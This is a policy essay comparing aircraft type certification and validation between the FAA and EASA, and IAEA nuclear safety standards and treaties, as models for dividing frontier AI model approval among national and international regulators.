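# Aircraft certification and nuclear safety standards as models for sharing AI approval between international and national regulators

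## Who approves an aircraft, a reactor and an AI model

Governments examine airliners and nuclear reactors before they can enter service. Manufacturers export both, so regulators in many countries have to consider the same design. An aviation authority usually approves an imported airliner by relying on most of the exporting country's findings. A nuclear regulator can draw on a large body of international safety standards when a reactor is imported, but it makes the licensing decision itself.

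Advanced AI raises the same question. When a developer offers a model to users in dozens of countries at once, who decides that it is safe enough, and must each country examine it again? Separate examinations would be slow, and many governments would struggle to staff them. A single examination would be quicker, but most countries would have to trust a regulator they do not control. A middle option is an international body, meaning an organisation of states that sets AI safety standards, examines models, or both, while national regulators do the rest.

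### Five jobs

"Approval" covers at least five jobs: writing safety standards, examining a design against them, issuing the approval, permitting use in a particular country, and monitoring the product in service so that approval can be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous. The same authority may examine the design and issue the approval, while each government permits use in its own country. A proposal for "international approval" of AI is unclear unless it specifies which of these jobs would move to the international level.

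| Job | Airliner | Power reactor | Frontier AI model (United States and Britain, late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standards | A UN agency sets broad ones; each country writes or adopts a detailed code | An international agency publishes them; each country regulates for itself | The US government has a voluntary testing framework, still unpublished in September |
| Examine the design | The designer's home authority in full; importing authorities in part | The regulator of the country where the plant will stand | The developer, plus government testers to whom it gives access |
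| Issue the approval | The home authority, then importing authorities | The same national regulator | Nobody |
| Permit use in a country | The country that registers each aircraft | The same national regulator, plant by plant | The developer, with the White House influencing who gets access |
| Monitor and withdraw | The home authority sends out mandatory safety information; the country of registration acts on it | The same national regulator | The developer; a US task force says it must report security incidents |

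The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standards for aircraft safety. It deliberately keeps the standards in *Annex 8 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) broad. They state objectives and leave the detail to national codes, which each country either writes for itself or adopts from another country. Aviation authorities issue *type certificates*, which the annex defines as proof that the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller meets the safety requirements of the issuing state. A second country with a different code therefore still has to decide whether the design meets its own requirements.

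The *State of Design*, the country with authority over the organisation responsible for the design, is responsible for issuing the first certificate. Its aviation authority, called the *certificating authority*, is the first to examine the design and does so in full. Under the annex, a state must withhold approval from an aircraft that it knows or suspects has dangerous features, even if no written requirement covers them. An AI examiner would need a similar power, since a new model may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to write a test for.

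The importing country's authority is the *validating authority*. In *validation*, it approves a design that another authority has certified, relying on some or all of that authority's findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American authority, calls the resulting certificates "validated" in its *Type Validation and Post-type Validation Procedures* (2017) to distinguish them from those it issues to American designers. *Acceptance* goes further than validation, because the first authority's approval counts in the second system without any technical involvement or separate approval by the second authority, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*, its page on its arrangement with the FAA. *Reliance* is the general word for one regulator using another's findings instead of doing its own examination.

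According to the FAA's *Original Design Approval*, the agency approves foreign designs only from countries that have a bilateral agreement with the United States, and normally only when the product will go on the American register or an American operator will use it. The FAA therefore decides whether to trust another country's authority before it considers any particular aircraft from that country.

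Approving a reactor involves fewer parties than approving an aircraft, so there are fewer terms to define. In this field, a *safety standard* is one of the principles, requirements or guides that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation counts more than 200 of them in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. A *nuclear licence* is a national regulator's permission to site, build or operate a nuclear installation. The IAEA describes regulating and assuring safety as a national responsibility that its standards help states meet.

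### Where AI stands

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined it by danger, as a highly capable general model that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities, and they acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. By contrast, ICAO's rules for large aeroplanes begin at 5,700 kilograms, a threshold that is easy to check. The American government was still working on its own definition in July 2026, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

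A *deployment approval* is permission to make an AI model available to users in a given country. The United States does not formally grant one. President Trump's executive order on frontier AI models offers developers a voluntary review before launch, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that it gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. A month later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves. CNBC cited two unnamed sources, while a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. Both accounts can be true, because a government can control who uses a model without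 having found that the model is safe.

The order in which governments examine a model has already caused friction between allies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico the reason was "Because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official added that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Within three weeks the administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story in The Straits Times.

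The order in the September claim is familiar from aviation, where the State of Design also examines first. But in aviation the second authority then receives findings it can use, whereas Britain would have had little to rely on. The White House finalised its testing framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text. A foreign regulator could not learn from public documents what an American test covers, let alone decide which parts to repeat.

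### Approving a design and approving its use

Each aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it, in addition to the type certificate for its design. The registering country must also keep checking that the aircraft remains fit to fly. ICAO treats type certification and airworthiness certification as independent responsibilities, which different states may hold. When the State of Design learns of a defect, it must send the necessary safety information to every country that has reported having the type on its register. Those countries either adopt the measures directly or assess the information and take appropriate action. If the State of Design suspends its type certificate, it must notify other countries immediately, and a country that suspends its own equivalent certificate must notify the State of Design.

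American nuclear law separates approval of a design from approval of a particular plant even more sharply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design without a chosen site or an application to build, according to its *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors*. The certification lasts 15 years and is renewable. Two Korean companies applied for certification of one such design, the APR1400, and NRC staff reviewed the application themselves. The commission can also approve a site before anyone has chosen a reactor for it. Even with both approvals, a company needs a licence for a particular plant before it can generate power. Using a certified design only saves the company from reopening settled design questions.

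The NRC calls the design "pre-approved" at that stage. The usual permission is then a combined licence, which includes both a construction permit and an operating licence with conditions.

AI approval can be divided in a similar way, between the model and its deployment. Each airliner needs its own certificate because it may leave the factory with a fault or wear out. Copies of an AI model are identical, but the setting differs between countries and customers: the filters around the model, the tools it can operate, the people who may use it, and whether the developer runs it on its own computers or lets anyone download it. Anderljung and colleagues treat deployment as a range of choices, from unrestricted release through release with safeguards to no release. One examination of a model's abilities could therefore serve many countries, each of which would then choose from that range.

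The separation has limits. Developers and users can improve a model after release, so Anderljung and colleagues want its risks reassessed when significant information about its abilities emerges. A model is also harder to withdraw than an aircraft. A country can ground the aircraft on its register, and a developer can switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded. The first country to permit the release of a downloadable model therefore decides, in practice, for the others.

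### When several states own the developer

Everything so far assumes that a product has one home country. Suppose several states jointly own the developer of a frontier model, with staff and computers spread among them. Each owner could then make the September argument that its officials should test first because the company was its own, so the argument could not settle which of them should. Countries outside the venture would also have a problem, because the governments best placed to examine the model would have a stake in its success.

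Aviation offers only a partial model for jointly approving a jointly owned product. European Union states have handed the certification of designs to a common agency, EASA, but formal responsibility stays with one member state. EASA's legal note, *Compatibility of the transfer of regulatory tasks to the Agency*, states that the agency acts on behalf of the State of Design and "does not become the State of design". ICAO did provide for shared responsibility when an international operating agency registers its aircraft on other than a national basis. The agency's member states are then jointly and severally bound, so each is responsible for the whole duty. ICAO's annex attaches no such note to its definition of the State of Design.

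Nuclear engineering has a closer case in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that several governments are building together at Cadarache in southern France. International law governs the organisation, but Article 14 of its founding agreement, as quoted by ITER, requires it to observe the host state's laws on nuclear safety and licensing. France's regulator approved the proposed design in 2012 but later ordered the project to postpone assembling the reactor until it had dealt with several safety issues, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reports that the regulator's successor has agreed to exempt the vessel from pressure rules derived from a different kind of reactor.

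The host country examines ITER's safety. This works because a reactor has a fixed location, and an accident would first harm the people around it. A developer can train an AI model in one country, run it from data centres in several others and sell it in all of them, and a mistake might not harm the host country at all. The owners of a joint AI venture could still name a host regulator, appoint a common agency as the Europeans did, or leave the first examination to an international body separate from the developer. Any of these would supply a first examiner, but countries outside the venture might not rely on its findings.

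### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how to divide the five jobs for AI. Treaties and written procedures show who formally holds each power. Accident inquiries can show what one regulator missed or failed to pass on while another was relying on it, but they cover only cases that went wrong. Audits and peer reviews by outsiders help show whether a regulator is competent enough for others to trust. Joint reviews and disputes over recognition show how far regulators will share work and what makes them stop. Scholarly proposals describe designs for AI that no government has tried, so they can clarify the choices but can't prove that any of them works. Governments' existing reviews of AI models are the most direct evidence of what states and developers will accept, but they are recent, partly secret and liable to change within weeks.

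## How one aviation authority validates another's certificate

Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, requires member countries to recognise the certificates of airworthiness that other members issue to aircraft on their own registers. The requirements behind a certificate must be at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An American-registered airliner can therefore fly to Paris without French officials examining its design.

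That duty no longer helps when a French airline buys the aircraft and moves it to the French register. France must then issue the certificate of airworthiness itself, and Article 33 does not oblige it to accept the American type certificate as proof that the design is safe. ICAO sets standards but does not certify aircraft, so countries that don't want to examine every imported design from scratch have to agree on terms with each other.

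The United States and the European Union have an aviation safety agreement that entered into force on 1 May 2011, according to EASA. Under Article 4 of the text, which the FAA publishes as *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side must accept the other agency's findings and approvals on the terms in the annexes. Under the same article, neither side recognises the other's standards unless an annex provides otherwise, so each keeps its own rules.

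The agreement also lets each side stop relying on the other. Each may set whatever level of safety it considers appropriate, change its rules even if the other objects, and act immediately against a danger if it informs the other side within 15 days. If consultations over a disputed finding fail, either side can suspend acceptance of the disputed findings 30 days after giving notice, but approvals that predate the suspension stay valid. Either side can leave the whole agreement on 60 days' notice. A government that relied on foreign AI tests under similar terms would be delegating the testing and could take it back within weeks.

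The FAA and EASA's rules for validating each other's certificates are in Revision 7 of their *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, which took effect on 18 November 2023. The FAA's list of versions, *US-EU Safety Agreement*, shows one amendment since then, effective from 10 June 2025. The amendment mainly simplified the paperwork for exported parts and created an easier route for approving modifications to individual used aircraft entering Europe. It did not change the classes, deadlines or work plans described below.

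### Three routes

| Route | Application to the validating authority | Its technical review | Its own approval document | Typical cases | Its deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | None | None | None | Minor design changes, most repairs, standard equipment | None |
| Streamlined validation | Yes | None | Yes | Familiar changes that alter a certificate; conventional piston engines and propellers | 15 working days for a design change, 20 for a type certificate |
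| Technical validation | Yes | Limited to agreed subjects | Yes | New aircraft; changes with novel features | 10 working days to acknowledge, 30 to ask for missing information, none for the decision |

Under acceptance, the validating authority may not learn of a change until it asks for a list to audit. Streamlined validation exists because some changes alter a legal document, such as the data sheet attached to a type certificate, and the validating authority has to reissue its own version, which it does without reviewing the engineering. The 15 or 20 days start when it receives a complete application, and the period is short because the work is clerical.

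The two agencies arrived at these routes gradually. Under Revision 5 of 2015, the FAA and EASA put every new type certificate through a four-phase validation, from general familiarisation to the final findings. In September 2017, Revision 6 extended acceptance to all repair designs and created a simple route for piston engines and propellers (Aviation Today, *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map*, 2017). It also required the validating authority to write a work plan whenever it wanted technical involvement (AviTrader, 2017). Complete aircraft are still not on the simple route.

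### What triggers a technical review

The validation route depends on whether a project is *Basic* or *Non-Basic*. The applicant proposes the classification and the certificating authority verifies it. Every new type certificate is Non-Basic, except for piston engines and propellers that need no new special terms. A major change to an existing design is Non-Basic if it meets any one of ten criteria.

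Several of the criteria concern novelty. One is technology that is new to the validating authority as a whole. Technology that is new only to the engineers on the project does not count, and managers have to brief their staff on it. Another is familiar technology used in a way that calls its basic principles into question. A third is a new method of proving that a design meets a requirement.

A project is also Non-Basic if any of three departures from the ordinary rules is new to the product. A *special condition* is an extra requirement that an authority writes when its rules do not adequately cover an unusual feature. An *exemption*, which EASA calls a deviation, releases the applicant from a requirement. An *equivalent level of safety* finding lets the applicant meet a requirement's purpose by other means.

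Each agency also publishes a list of *safety emphasis items*, subjects it wants to watch in every product of a given class. The items include new standards that either agency has little experience with, requirements that the two agencies interpret differently enough to force a design change, and known safety problems. The agencies intend to shorten these lists. When the validating authority is confident that its counterpart understands an item, it can move that item to a second part of the list, where the item no longer triggers a review.

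The size of a change matters less than how familiar EASA is with it. In October 2026, EASA approved an upgrade for older HondaJets, which are American-built business jets, according to *EASA Validates HondaJet APMG-S Upgrade Package for Europe* (Comoglio, 2026). The upgrade adds 300 pounds to the maximum take-off weight and installs new avionics. Under the criteria, whether EASA needs to review new avionics depends largely on whether it has dealt with the same technology and the same kind of proof before.

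Most frontier models would fail such a test, because developers release them to do things that earlier models could not. A second regulator using aviation's criteria would therefore nearly always have grounds for a technical review. The 15-day route is meant for conventional products, so it would suit minor updates but doesn't show that countries could approve new models within days of each other.

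The validating authority must accept the certificating authority's Basic classification and issue its own approval before it can review whether the project belonged in that class. In a technical validation, it can flag a doubtful classification for later review but must carry on in the meantime. The rule prevents the validating authority from reopening an examination by arguing about the category. But it also means that a wrongly classified change can be flying before anyone at the validating authority looks at it.

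### Whose requirements the first authority applies

When an American design needs European approval, the FAA certifies that it meets EASA's requirements, rather than checking it against American rules and leaving EASA to decide whether those rules are good enough for Europe. EASA does the same for the FAA when a European design needs American approval.

The certificating authority can do this by checking the design directly against the importing side's code. With less work, it can check the design against its own code and the *significant standards differences*, which are the points where meeting the importing side's standard would require a change to the design or its manuals, an extra demonstration, or a limit on how operators use the aircraft. Either the American or the European standard can be the stricter one. Both codes change over time, so each list of differences applies only to a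 particular pair of versions. If the agencies disagree about what a rule means, the agency whose rule it is decides.

Repairs are an exception because the FAA and EASA accept each other's standards for them, as well as each other's examinations. Once EASA has approved the design of a repair, the FAA treats it as approved without determining whether it meets American requirements, and EASA does the same for repair designs approved by the FAA.

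For AI, the general rule separates the decision about how much risk a country will tolerate from the decision about who measures that risk. A country could set a stricter limit than the United States on, say, a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and still ask American testers to measure the model against that limit. It would have to define the limit precisely enough for the testers to apply. The testers would have to accept the extra work, as the FAA does, and disclose their methods, whereas the White House kept its testing framework unpublished in September.

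People outside government make some of the findings that each authority accepts from the other. The FAA authorises private individuals and organisations, called *designees*, to make some findings for it, and many of them work for the manufacturer. EASA approves companies' design organisations to do comparable work. Under the agreement, each side gives these findings the same validity as the agency's own, although any system of delegation introduced after 2011 must first go through confidence-building measures. When EASA relies on the FAA, it therefore relies partly on the manufacturer's own engineers. AI regulators that relied on each other would likewise depend partly on developers, who carry out much of the testing of their own models.

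### A conventional light aircraft

Suppose a German company designs a four-seat aircraft with one piston engine and a propeller. The engine and propeller already have type certificates. The aircraft flies no higher than 18,000 feet and cruises at 150 knots. EASA is the certificating authority, and the company wants to sell the aircraft in the United States.

The design is Non-Basic because the aircraft is new, even if it looks ordinary. In October 2024 the agencies agreed on a lighter process for such cases. In *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft*, Daeschler (2024), EASA's certification director, wrote to the FAA that both agencies had limited resources and should concentrate them on innovative and higher-risk projects. The letter's annex, reissued on 25 February 2026, defines "low-risk" aircraft as gliders, balloons, small helicopters with one main rotor and one anti-torque system, and small aeroplanes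 below certain speed and altitude limits. All must have a conventional architecture, meaning that they resemble products both agencies have already approved. The German aircraft would not qualify if it had a battery-electric engine.

The company applies through EASA as usual. EASA examines the aircraft against the European requirements, using methods of proof it already accepts, and then against the American requirements, including the published differences. The FAA reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, and the noise and emissions data, even if the design involves a subject on its own list of safety emphasis items. It has two months from receiving the documents to comment. If the design turns out to need an American special condition or a new method of proof, the FAA handles that point itself.

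EASA passes the FAA's comments to the company and makes sure the company acts on them. EASA then sends the FAA a statement that the aircraft meets the American certification basis and another that the company has dealt with the comments, and the FAA issues its type certificate.

Even this light review is meant to be temporary. The agencies record their comments on manuals, the FAA trains EASA staff in what American manuals must contain, and the two hold a yearly workshop on recurring problems. If the problems have gone after two years, they want to stop reviewing the manuals systematically. Eventually they want to accept low-risk products automatically, which would require revising the 2011 agreement. The two agencies have, in effect, picked the documents on which they still disagree and set up a way to tell when the disagreement has ended. Two AI testing bodies could do the same with few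 new procedures, starting with one part of each other's test reports.

### An airliner with novel flight controls

Suppose an American manufacturer designs an airliner whose software moves the control surfaces in a way that no certificated airliner has used. The FAA is the certificating authority. The manufacturer wants European airlines to have the aircraft from the start, so it asks for *concurrent* validation, in which EASA works alongside the FAA. It could instead ask for *sequential* validation once the FAA had nearly finished, but that would risk a late redesign, because nobody may have considered the European requirements while the design was still easy to change.

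The FAA sends EASA an application package. It describes the aircraft, lists the European requirements that should apply, and explains how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets them. The FAA also lists its own exemptions and special conditions, the formal issues it has raised, and all novel or unusual features. EASA acknowledges the package within 10 working days and asks for missing information within 30, after which no deadline applies.

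EASA then writes a *work plan*, which records the certification basis (the requirements the design must meet) and lists which parts of the design EASA will examine and how closely. The flight controls go into the plan because they are new technology and need a special condition. Any safety emphasis item that the design touches also goes in. EASA cannot add the landing gear out of general caution. If it tried, the FAA would have to challenge the entry through the agencies' dispute procedure, which starts with the two project managers and moves up through their superiors. For everything outside the plan, the FAA determines on EASA's behalf whether the design meets the European requirements.

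In the next stage, *technical familiarisation*, EASA's engineers meet with the manufacturer. The FAA arranges these meetings and normally attends. The engineers study how the company intends to prove the controls safe: its assumptions, the conditions under which its analysis holds, and the quantities on which the result depends. They do not yet read test reports. An engineer who wants to read one must justify the request and get a manager's approval. The usual grounds are that the issue is new to EASA and calls for judgement, or that it resembles something involved in an earlier accident or incident.

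The agencies can save further work by writing joint papers on difficult issues or agreeing on a single certification basis that satisfies both codes. EASA might make some findings for both agencies, for example where a supplier runs tests in Europe. Late in the programme, when an aircraft is available, EASA's pilots normally fly it. They may find problems that were not apparent from the paperwork, but they are not supposed to repeat the FAA's tests.

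EASA keeps more of the work for itself in two other areas. The first is operating data, such as the minimum training syllabus for pilots, which a European type certificate includes. The American system has no equivalent for most of this, so EASA's own experts check it. The second is noise. The manufacturer must submit its test plan at least 90 days before testing, and the validating authority's staff or designees must witness the tests unless the agencies have agreed to delegate the findings. How far one agency relies on another evidently depends on legal history as well as risk. Noise is less dangerous than an untried flight-control system, but American law requires the FAA to assess it, and the older agreements with individual European countries did not cover it.

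When EASA has finished the items in its plan, it tells the FAA in writing. The FAA completes its own certification and sends EASA a *statement of compliance*, which can be a single sentence certifying that the airliner meets EASA's certification basis. EASA then issues its type certificate based on that statement and its own work on the flight controls.

### Keeping confidence

Each agency audits a sample of the approvals it did not review. It audits accepted approvals every year, choosing the sample from a list that the other agency supplies. It audits streamlined validations afterwards to check whether the projects were Basic. It can do these audits at its own offices and ask for the full application package. The agencies use the results to train staff, update the lists of safety emphasis items and revise the procedures. Neither agency should use the results to question a certificate already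 issued, unless the auditors find an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental requirements.

The validating authority also records how many Basic projects it receives and how long each approval takes. For Non-Basic projects, it adds the staff hours it spent and, for new type certificates, the flight-test hours and the number of new formal issues it raised. The stated purpose is to reduce the validating authority's involvement. These figures measure effort and speed, but not how often the certificating authority was wrong, so an agency that stopped looking for errors would score well. An AI arrangement that copied these figures should at least add how often a second test of the same model produced a different result.

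A Certification Oversight Board of managers from both agencies reviews the figures every year and hears disputes that lower levels could not resolve. Issues that also concern Canada and Brazil can go to a team of the four authorities. The Certification Oversight Board reports to the Bilateral Oversight Board, which the FAA and the European Commission chair together. Each side has one vote and the Bilateral Oversight Board decides by consensus, so neither can overrule the other. With no outside arbitrator, a side that remains dissatisfied can only abide by the decision or suspend acceptance.

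Each agency must tell the other about significant changes to its legal duties, organisation, key staff or systems of delegation, since any of these could undermine the other's judgement that it is competent. The agencies supplement these duties with political declarations. In June 2026 they made ten commitments, including to exchange more information on safety oversight and to streamline and harmonise the approval of advanced technologies (FAA, 2026). They had made similar pledges in June and December 2024. AFM's *Bilateral Safety Pledge Targets Simulator and Training Modernisation* (2026) points out that the latest pledge changes no requirements by itself. Harmonisation remains unfinished after 15 years of the agreement. In November 2026 EASA still aimed to align more closely with FAA certification for helicopters, according to AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026).

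### After approval

The two authorities keep working together after validation, because defects often appear only in service. Suppose European airlines report a fault in the imaginary airliner's flight controls. The European authorities pass reports of potentially unsafe conditions to the FAA, which investigates as the authority of the State of Design. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the type, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or limit the use of the aircraft. The FAA sends EASA a copy on publication, or warns EASA beforehand in an emergency. It also gives EASA the number of aircraft affected worldwide, the availability of parts, and an estimate of labour and cost.

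EASA normally adopts the FAA's measures, but it does not have to wait for them. If it believes the aircraft is unsafe and the FAA has not acted, it should first consult the FAA. The FAA can agree and issue a directive, or send its objections in writing. If EASA still wants to proceed after considering the objections, it informs the managers on both sides in a teleconference and issues its own directive. Any later design change that affects this directive becomes Non-Basic, which gives EASA a technical role in the disputed subject. The authority of the country where an aircraft is registered has the final say over that aircraft.

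EASA defers to the FAA on some matters that the FAA decides for itself, although the two agencies describe each other as equals. If the FAA revokes the certificate of an American design, then under the procedures EASA revokes its corresponding certificate once notified, but if EASA revokes the certificate of a European design, the FAA investigates and makes its own decision. An FAA-approved alternative way of complying with an American directive also usually counts in Europe automatically, whereas the FAA must itself approve every European alternative.

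AI regulators would need this part of the system early. A model may show a dangerous ability only after millions of people have used it, and this may happen in a country that did not test the model. That country would need a designated authority to report to, a right to the original test results, and the freedom to restrict the model even when the home authority disagrees.

### Products with several home countries

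EASA, Europe's common aviation agency, is a precedent for sharing approval. The EU established it in 2003, according to the UK's aviation authority, the CAA. Before then, the FAA dealt with European countries individually, on different terms. It accepted French approvals of modifications only for products designed in France, but accepted German approvals for German and American products and some Airbus aircraft. Under the 2011 agreement, the FAA deals with one agency and treats designs from every EU country equally.

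The member states moved only part of the work to EASA. It examines designs and issues type certificates, while national authorities issue certificates of airworthiness to individual aircraft and approve many of the factories. Even this partial transfer depends on EU law that binds every member to the same rules, which an international AI body would lack at first. Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein also belong to EASA, but the agreement with the United States does not apply to them because they are outside the EU.

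CFM International is a closer parallel to a jointly owned AI developer. It makes airliner engines and is a joint venture between GE Aerospace of the United States and Safran of France, so two authorities could each claim a home interest in its products. The FAA and EASA responded with an arrangement for this one company. By October 2011, their *Technical Implementation Procedures* (2011) included a "Management Plan for CFM International SA" as an appendix.

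More generally, Revision 7 lets the FAA and EASA agree in writing how to divide their regulatory responsibilities, including the duty to keep the product safe in service, when a joint venture designs a product under one agency's jurisdiction and manufactures it under the other's. The two agencies' heads of certification approve these special arrangements. If a situation is likely to recur, the agencies are supposed to revise the general procedures to cover it.

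The CFM precedent suggests that regulators of a joint AI venture could divide their responsibilities in a contract-like document covering that one developer, without a new treaty or organisation. The precedent is limited, because only two authorities had to agree, each already trusted the other, and engines were a familiar product. Five or six owner states with unequal testing bodies would find it much harder to agree.

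When the owner of an aircraft design sells it to a company across the Atlantic, the aviation authorities on both sides must agree to transfer the duties of the State of Design. If they cannot agree, the original authority may revoke the certificate and notify the other countries concerned that nobody is responsible for the design any longer. The owners of an AI venture would need a similar fallback in case the host country withdrew, and would have to decide who could switch the model off.

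### Where the written rules stop

EASA's work plan is only as good as the application, because its scope depends on which features the manufacturer describes as novel and whether the FAA agrees with the description. In a concurrent validation, the plan can grow as the design changes, but only if someone tells EASA about the change and explains why it matters. EASA may ask for design data and the FAA's findings at any time, but its engineers have no reason to ask about a change they don't know has happened.

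Revision 7 also does not show whether the FAA has enough specialists to apply two sets of requirements properly, or whether an EASA manager who knows that the oversight board tracks staff hours will sign a request to read one more test report. The evidence on such questions comes from how people act under pressure. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, investigators obtained the emails, meeting records and test results of the people who had applied the rules.

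## How nuclear safety standards leave licensing to national regulators

The first AP1000, a reactor of American design, started up in 2018 at Sanmen in eastern China. The NRC had certified the design in 2006, but the certificate had no legal force in China, so the Chinese regulator carried out its own review and issued its own permits. An aviation authority in that position would have examined the novel parts and relied on the FAA for the rest. Nuclear regulators share a set of standards and often read one another's reports, but they have no general agreement under which one of them licenses a plant because another has found that the design complies.

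### Whom the standards bind

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, authorises it to "establish or adopt" safety standards in consultation with other UN bodies.

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute gives the agency the power to set safety standards but limits where they apply. The agency applies them to its own operations, to projects that use materials, equipment or services it supplies, and to a country's other nuclear activities only "at the request of a State" (Colgan, Delattre and Pinak, *IAEA Safety Standards*). A government that obtains a research reactor through the IAEA must therefore accept the standards, but one that builds a power station without the agency's help has no such obligation under this article. In a foreword to the *Fundamental Safety Principles* (IAEA, 2006), Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, wrote that the agency must use the standards and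 that a state "can apply" them through its own regulations.

National regulators do much of the drafting of IAEA safety standards. IAEA staff propose an outline, and committees of officials from member countries review it and the drafts that follow. Governments then have several months to comment before a commission of senior regulators endorses the text. Largely the same people therefore decide what the standards contain and, later, whether to follow them. This makes the standards realistic but also gives any large nuclear country many chances to soften a draft it dislikes.

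The standards have three tiers, which become more specific and less forceful from top to bottom. *Optimisation*, the central idea in the rule on everyday radiation exposure, appears in all three: the *Fundamental Safety Principles* at the top, then the requirements known as GSR Part 3, then a guide called *Occupational Radiation Protection*. It means that a plant must keep doses below the legal limit and then reduce them further wherever that is reasonable, given the cost and other social factors. Regulators often call this ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable".

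| Tier | Typical verb | Who approves it | What it asks for on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Fundamentals | must | The IAEA's Board of Governors | Principle 5: the highest level of safety that is reasonably achievable |
| Safety Requirements | shall | The Board of Governors | Requirement 11: regulators set and enforce rules on optimisation, and licence holders optimise protection |
| Safety Guides | should | The director general | Employers consider shielding, layout and working methods from the design stage, and plan doses in advance |

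GSR Part 3 also contains numerical dose limits. Workers may receive an average of up to 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year. (A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, and natural sources give the average person about 2.4 a year.) A regulator can easily check whether a worker has exceeded 50 millisieverts. The IAEA leaves national regulators to judge whether a plant could reasonably have spent more on shielding.

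An AI body could divide its rules in the same way, putting a few lasting principles at the top and test methods in guides that it can reissue quickly. But the nuclear example suggests that countries would disagree most over the meaning of words such as "reasonable", which the guides can only partly settle.

### A treaty without penalties

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 persuaded many governments that voluntary standards were not enough. Experts met seven times between 1992 and 1994 to prepare a treaty, and more than 80 countries attended the conference that completed it. The resulting *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) covers civil nuclear power stations on land.

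The main provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety concern institutions. Article 7 requires every member to have national safety requirements, a licensing system, inspections, and the power to suspend or revoke licences, and to prohibit operating a plant without a licence. Article 8 requires a regulator with enough authority, expertise, money and staff, and an "effective separation" between regulating nuclear energy and promoting it. Article 9 gives the licence holder prime responsibility for safety and requires the state to make sure the holder meets it. The preamble reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation.

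According to the IAEA, the negotiators based these obligations largely on safety principles it had published in 1993. In effect, they made the top tier of the standards binding law and left the detailed tiers voluntary. Article 15 includes one of those principles, ALARA, by requiring each member to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable. It also requires members to ensure that nobody receives more than the national dose limit.

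The convention has no penalties, no inspectors and no court. If members disagree about what an article means, under Article 29 they must consult one another at a meeting. Each member reports on its own compliance, and the others review the report and ask questions.

This leniency arose partly because several eastern European countries in the early 1990s got much of their electricity from Soviet-designed reactors that Western regulators considered unsafe. Article 6 therefore required all reasonably practicable improvements to existing plants. If a plant could not be improved enough, its government had to plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but could take its energy needs into account when setting the date. Penalties would have given those governments a reason to stay outside the treaty, and other countries would then have learned less about their reactors. Countries with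 well-regarded regulators were also reluctant to let outsiders overrule those regulators.

### The amendment that became a declaration

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an addition to Article 18 in December 2013 to make it stricter, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). New plants would have to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The disputed part applied the same objectives to existing plants, so that owners could identify and make improvements. That could mean expensive rebuilding for countries with dozens of old reactors.

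Diplomats told Reuters that the United States had derailed the proposal (The Japan Times, 2015). Opponents argued that an amendment would stall in national parliaments. They had a point about the procedure, because an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the members ratify it, and then only for those that have ratified it. But the argument also suited governments that disliked the amendment's content.

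The 77 members met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. According to the IAEA, the conference's chair, Rafael Grossi, offered a declaration as "an alternative consensus outcome" once it was clear that the Swiss text would fail. The members adopted the *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) the same day. It sets an objective for new plants similar to the one in the Swiss text. Owners of existing plants are to assess them regularly and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable" or achievable, and national rules are to take the IAEA's standards into account. The declaration is not legally binding, but Germany's environment ministry noted that members must report on how they put its principles into national rules.

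In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, said of the result that without the support of major nuclear countries "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved". In ENSI's own announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called it a success for nuclear safety and for Switzerland. The two statements are compatible if the aim was to get the principle agreed, but the Swiss had asked for the principle to be a duty, and countries only promised to follow it.

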